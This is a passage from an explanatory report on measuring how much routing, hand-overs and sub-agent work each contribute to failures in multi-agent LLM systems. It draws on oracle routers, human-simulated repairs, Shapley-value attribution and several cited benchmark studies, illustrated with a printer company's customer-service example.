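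A member of staff can replace every step after the orchestrator chooses a sub-agent. This person reads the customer's own words and does by hand what the chosen sub-agent should have done. This removes poor hand-over messages and broken tools as well as the sub-agent's own mistakes, so "sub-agent work" here covers all 27 failures among the correctly routed requests.

| | Orchestrator's own choices | Oracle router |
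|---|---|---|
| Real sub-agents | 157 successes | 170 |
| Perfect sub-agent work | 184 | 200 |

With the oracle router, the 180 requests that were already routed correctly still produce 153 successes. If the other 20 then succeed at the same rate of 85%, they add 17, for a total of 170. If the orchestrator still chooses the routes but the sub-agents work perfectly, all 180 correctly routed requests succeed. The misrouted requests do no better, because a person who has only the technical sub-agent's tools can't issue a refund. The same 4 still recover, for a total of 184.

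The team needs new runs only to check the figure of 170. It already has the 157, and the 184 and the 200 follow from the definition of perfect work. For the new runs, the team can send the 20 misrouted requests to the right sub-agents. If 17 succeed, the success rate is 85%, with a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

The team also has to decide what a perfect sub-agent does with a request meant for another one. If it always returned the request and the orchestrator then chose correctly, all 200 would succeed without an oracle router, and misrouting would only add time and expense. The figures in the table are instead based on misrouted runs ending as they did in the original test.

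### An early experiment with image captions

In 2011, Parikh and Zitnick replaced parts of vision systems with people to measure how much each part's faults mattered. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, used people to simulate repairs to an image-captioning system to find out which repairs its designers should make.

The captioning system had three components. A visual detector listed words for what it found in the image. A language model turned the words into 500 possible captions without seeing the image, and a reranker chose the best one. The researchers paid online workers to correct one component's output, fed the corrected version back into the system, and had workers judge the final captions. They did this for 1,000 images.

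| Repair | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The experiment showed that improving the reranker would help more than improving the detector, the opposite of what the designers had assumed. The version with all three repairs cost $1,850, which is much cheaper than building a better detector to test that assumption.

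These repairs did not make the components perfect. Workers could remove bad captions from the language model's output but not write better ones, so the 1.5-point gain reflects filtering rather than a better language model. For the reranker, workers could only choose from its ten best captions, and for 19% of the images most workers found none that fitted.

Some corrections made the result worse. The detector wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. After workers corrected the list, the language model produced a caption about a person, because a teddy bear in glasses was unlikely according to its statistics. So the printer company can't assume that correct routing will help every request, and has to run the oracle router to measure the effect.

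Nushi and colleagues also suggest simulating imperfect repairs by using only some of the workers' corrections. This would give the printer company a more realistic target than perfect routing. Correcting half of the 20 misroutes would raise routing accuracy from 90% to 95% and, at the assumed 85% success rate, add six or seven successes.

### Dividing the 43 failures

Perfect routing alone adds 13 successes and perfect sub-agent work alone adds 27, but together they add 43. The other 3 are misrouted requests that would also fail with the right sub-agent, so they need both repairs. Whichever repair comes second gets the credit for them:

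| Order of repairs | Gain from routing | Gain from sub-agent work |
|---|---|---|
| Routing first | 13 | 30 |
| Sub-agent work first | 16 | 27 |
| Average | 14.5 | 28.5 |

The averages in the last row are Shapley values, named after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed the method in 1953 for dividing the gains of a group among its members. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as the canonical starting point for allocating contributions. For a system with n parts, the Shapley value of part i is

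φ(i) = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here S is a set of parts that the team has already replaced, |S| is the number of parts in it, and v(S) is the number of successes with those parts replaced. The fraction containing factorials is the share of all possible replacement orders in which exactly the parts in S come before part i. With two parts, each of the two orders has a weight of one half.

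The values always add up to the total gain, here 43, so a team can divide the whole shortfall without having to decide which repair comes first. But the number of versions to test doubles with each added part. It would make sense for the printer company to treat the hand-over message as a third part, since poor messages caused 10 of the failures, but it would then need results for eight combinations instead of four.

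The split also depends on how the misrouted requests would fare with the right sub-agent, since they may be harder than average:

| Success rate of misrouted requests with the right sub-agent | Successes with perfect routing | Routing's share | Sub-agent work's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 170 | 14.5 | 28.5 |
| 60% | 165 | 12 | 31 |
| 20% | 157 | 8 | 35 |

At 60%, the oracle router adds only 8 successes when it comes first but still adds 16 when it comes second, so its average is 12.

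The last row shows why a Shapley value is a poor forecast of the gain from a single repair. At 20%, the misrouted requests do no better with the right sub-agent than they did in the original test, so perfect routing alone would gain the company nothing. Routing's Shapley value is still 8, because perfect routing would help once the sub-agents were perfect too. A team deciding what to repair next should look at the gain from each repair alone. The Shapley value is more suitable for reporting how much of the shortfall belongs to each part.

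### Shapley values with real replacements

Replacing a module's model with a better one tests an improvement that a company can buy, unlike a perfect sub-agent. In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided an agent into four modules, for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. All four initially ran on a small model, Llama 3 8B. The researchers then tested all 16 combinations of modules running on either Llama 3 8B or a replacement model, and calculated each module's Shapley value. They repeated this with nine replacement models.

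Which module mattered most depended on the task. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the replacement, the score for planning the joint work of several robots rose from 9% to 93%. Reasoning accounted for 39 of the 84 points gained and action for 32. On theorem proving, the score rose from 5% to 85%, and action accounted for 66 of the 80 points.

Testing one replacement at a time could have missed some of the benefit. On algebra problems, replacing the planning module alone lowered the score from 21.6% to 18.4%. Replacing both the planning and action modules brought the score to 63.2%, and replacing the reasoning module as well raised it to 78.0%.

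Shapley values also depend on the system receiving the replacements. When the researchers changed the starting model to GPT-3.5 Turbo and repeated the robot tasks, 92% of the pairs of replacement models kept the same order for reasoning, but only 58% did for reflection, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The printer company should therefore recalculate the values after a major change to its system, especially for parts with small effects.

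In a similar experiment, *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components that developers add to an agent's instructions. With Llama 3.1 8B on questions that require facts from several documents, scored from 0 to 1, tool use had a Shapley value of +0.177. Planning had a value of −0.029, so on average it made the agent worse. The figure for tool use probably overstates the benefit of the tools themselves, because that component also contained the command for submitting an answer.

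Adding a set of instructions for structured reasoning to tool use alone lowered the score by 0.068, but adding it to tool use, planning and reflection raised the score by 0.094. If this reversal is real, testing components one at a time would give misleading results.

However, these two differences came from single runs on 100 questions. When Liu repeated some of the combinations ten times, the drop of 0.068 shrank to 0.018, which was not statistically significant. The combination of all four components scored 0.254 in the single run but averaged 0.170 over the ten runs. The reversal may therefore be partly or wholly due to chance. A Shapley value combines many such differences, so a team should repeat the runs before acting on a small value.

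The combinations hardly differed with a stronger model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Of the eight that Liu tested, those with one to five components all scored between 0.395 and 0.398. Unneeded instructions may lower current models' scores less than they lowered Llama 3.1 8B's.

### Oracle routers that choose with hindsight

The printer company's oracle router follows labels written in advance. Another kind of oracle lets every agent try the task, then picks one that succeeded. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this second kind as an upper limit on its own router's performance. The paper's four agents ran on Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and any of them could attempt any task.

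The router works like an auction. Each agent writes a short plan, and the system estimates the plan's cost from its length and the agent's price. It estimates the plan's quality partly from scores that all four agents give it. Cheaper agents can then revise their plans using examples from past auctions, and the winner carries out the task. The researchers tested this on 753 tasks that human experts had solved in anything from a few seconds to an hour:

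| | Research questions | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Largest agent on every task | 63.8% | 58.4% |
| Auction | 67.3% | 61.1% |
| Oracle router | 77.9% | 68.4% |

The auction closed about a quarter of the gap between the largest agent and the oracle. None of the four existing routers in the comparison beat the largest agent overall. Even the oracle failed on 22% of the research questions and 32% of the coding tasks, because none of the agents could solve them, so better routing can't fix those failures.

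Routing could have improved results most on moderately hard tasks. On research questions that took people between 2.5 and 12.5 minutes, the largest agent succeeded 33% of the time and the oracle 56%. On those that took up to an hour, the figures were 12.5% and 25%. An average over all tasks does not show this difference, so a team should calculate the oracle's gain separately for each type of request.

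An oracle with hindsight overstates what a real router could achieve, because it benefits from luck. If four equally good agents each have an independent 50% chance of solving a task, at least one succeeds 94% of the time, but a router that has to choose one beforehand can't do better than 50%. The same problem affects a figure that *OrchestraBench* cites from another study, *Beyond the Strongest*. On difficult science questions, at least one agent was right 95.5% of the time, while the orchestrated system scored 87.4%. *OrchestraBench* treats the 8-point difference as correct answers that orchestration discarded. But the questions are multiple choice, so some of those answers were probably lucky guesses that no orchestrator could have recognised.

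Disagreement with an oracle doesn't always lower the success rate, either. The smallest agent could have answered 61% of the research questions that the auction gave to the largest. A routing score based on the oracle's choices would count all of these assignments as errors, though their main effect was to raise the cost. The oracle's own cost is misleadingly low because it excludes the cost of running all four agents, and because the oracle picks the cheapest agent whenever all four fail.

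The printer company's label-based oracle avoids the problem of luck, but it is only as good as the labels, and it is informative only if the sub-agents run. In the small routing test in *OrchestraBench*, an LLM router matched the oracle by getting all 26 cases right. An oracle scores 100% on such a test by definition, so the comparison doesn't measure how many more tasks would succeed. Gao and colleagues used earlier pass rates to estimate the gain, but only full runs can confirm such an estimate.

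Alazraki and colleagues also calculated Shapley values for their four agents by removing them in every combination. Without the stored examples from past auctions, the largest agent always had the highest value, even for types of task for which the auction usually chose another agent. It still helped score the other agents' plans. A company that dropped a sub-agent because it received few requests could lose this indirect help.

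### Removing the orchestrator

An oracle router shows how much bad routing choices hurt results, but agents still hand work to one another. To measure the effect of dividing the work at all, a team can compare the system with a single agent that has every tool. *AgentArch* (2025) made this comparison with six models on two simulated business tasks, handling time-off requests and customer service, each with 60 test requests. It tested 18 configurations, combining three ways of organising the agents with six settings for how they called tools, shared information and did calculations.

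A run counted as a success only if the system used the right tools with the right arguments and reached the right final decision. On the customer-service task, which had 31 tools and nine sub-agents, an orchestrator helped with the decision but often not with the overall score. The ranges below cover the configurations that used the models' built-in format for tool calls:

| Model | Organisation | Right final decision | Success |
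|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Orchestrator | 98–99% | 15–17% |
| GPT-4.1 | Single agent | 79–87% | 20–22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Orchestrator | 84–88% | 15–17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Single agent | 73–76% | 33–35% |
| o3-mini | Orchestrator | 89–94% | 19–22% |
| o3-mini | Single agent | 14–18% | 1–2% |

The team would choose an orchestrator for all three models if it judged only the final decision, but a single agent for GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4 if it also required the right tools and arguments. The printer company needs both, because telling a customer that a refund is due doesn't help unless someone also issues it.

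The best organisation also changed with the task. On requests for time off, o3-mini did far better as a single agent (55–57%) than with an orchestrator (3–6%). Shu and colleagues, however, had found an advantage for the orchestrator in all three of their domains. A company can't use either study to decide whether its own system should have an orchestrator, particularly as all these models are now old.

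*AgentArch* also compared showing each agent every earlier tool call and result with showing it only summaries from the earlier agents. The choice made little difference to the scores. The printer company could run the same comparison by attaching the full conversation to every hand-over message. If its 10 failures from poor messages disappeared, attaching the conversation would be a simple fix, and if they didn't, the team should recheck how it classified them.

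### Simulating the sub-agents

All the experiments so far run real agents, which is expensive and makes the results depend on how good the sub-agents are. In *OrchBench*, Ren, He and colleagues (2026) argue for judging the orchestrator's plan without running any sub-agents. They give a model a job they have already divided into subtasks, along with a list of which subtasks need results from which others. The model assigns the subtasks to agents and states what information each agent should pass on and how much to shorten it.

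A simulator then works through the plan by fixed rules, so the same plan always gets the same score. If a subtask needs another agent's result and the plan doesn't pass it on, the simulator counts that result at half its quality. It also lowers the quality when an agent has to compress information to fit its memory limit. The final score is the average of quality, speed and token efficiency.

To check the simulator, the researchers had six models run real jobs in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. The models' simulated scores correlated with the quality of their real work at 0.816 (1 is a perfect correlation). The simulation used 1.3% of the tokens and 10.3% of the time of the real runs.

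Six models are very few for estimating a correlation. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.98. When the researchers left out one model at a time, the correlation ranged from 0.42 to 0.95. The simulated scores for speed and economy did not predict the real time and token use at all.

The simulator did help improve some real plans. For 20 jobs, it looked for one additional hand-over that would raise the simulated quality. With these additions, the average score of the real work rose from 3.75 to 4.15 out of 5. The researchers compared the new plans only with the originals, so it isn't clear whether the simulator chose particularly useful hand-overs or almost any extra one would have helped.

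The method also leaves out much of what an orchestrator does. Because the researchers divide the job in advance, the test can't show whether a model would divide it sensibly. The simulated agents are interchangeable, so sending a refund to the technical sub-agent would carry no penalty, and the simulator would not detect any of the printer company's 20 misroutes. The simulator would be more useful for finding plans that leave out a needed transfer of information. In jobs with 100 subtasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's plans averaged less than one missing transfer, while Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini's averaged almost 23.

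Ren and colleagues recommend screening plans in the simulator, then testing the promising ones in the real system. This could save a lot of money for a company comparing many orchestrators on long jobs. The printer company's runs are short, and it would learn more about its routing by sending its 20 misrouted requests to the right sub-agents.
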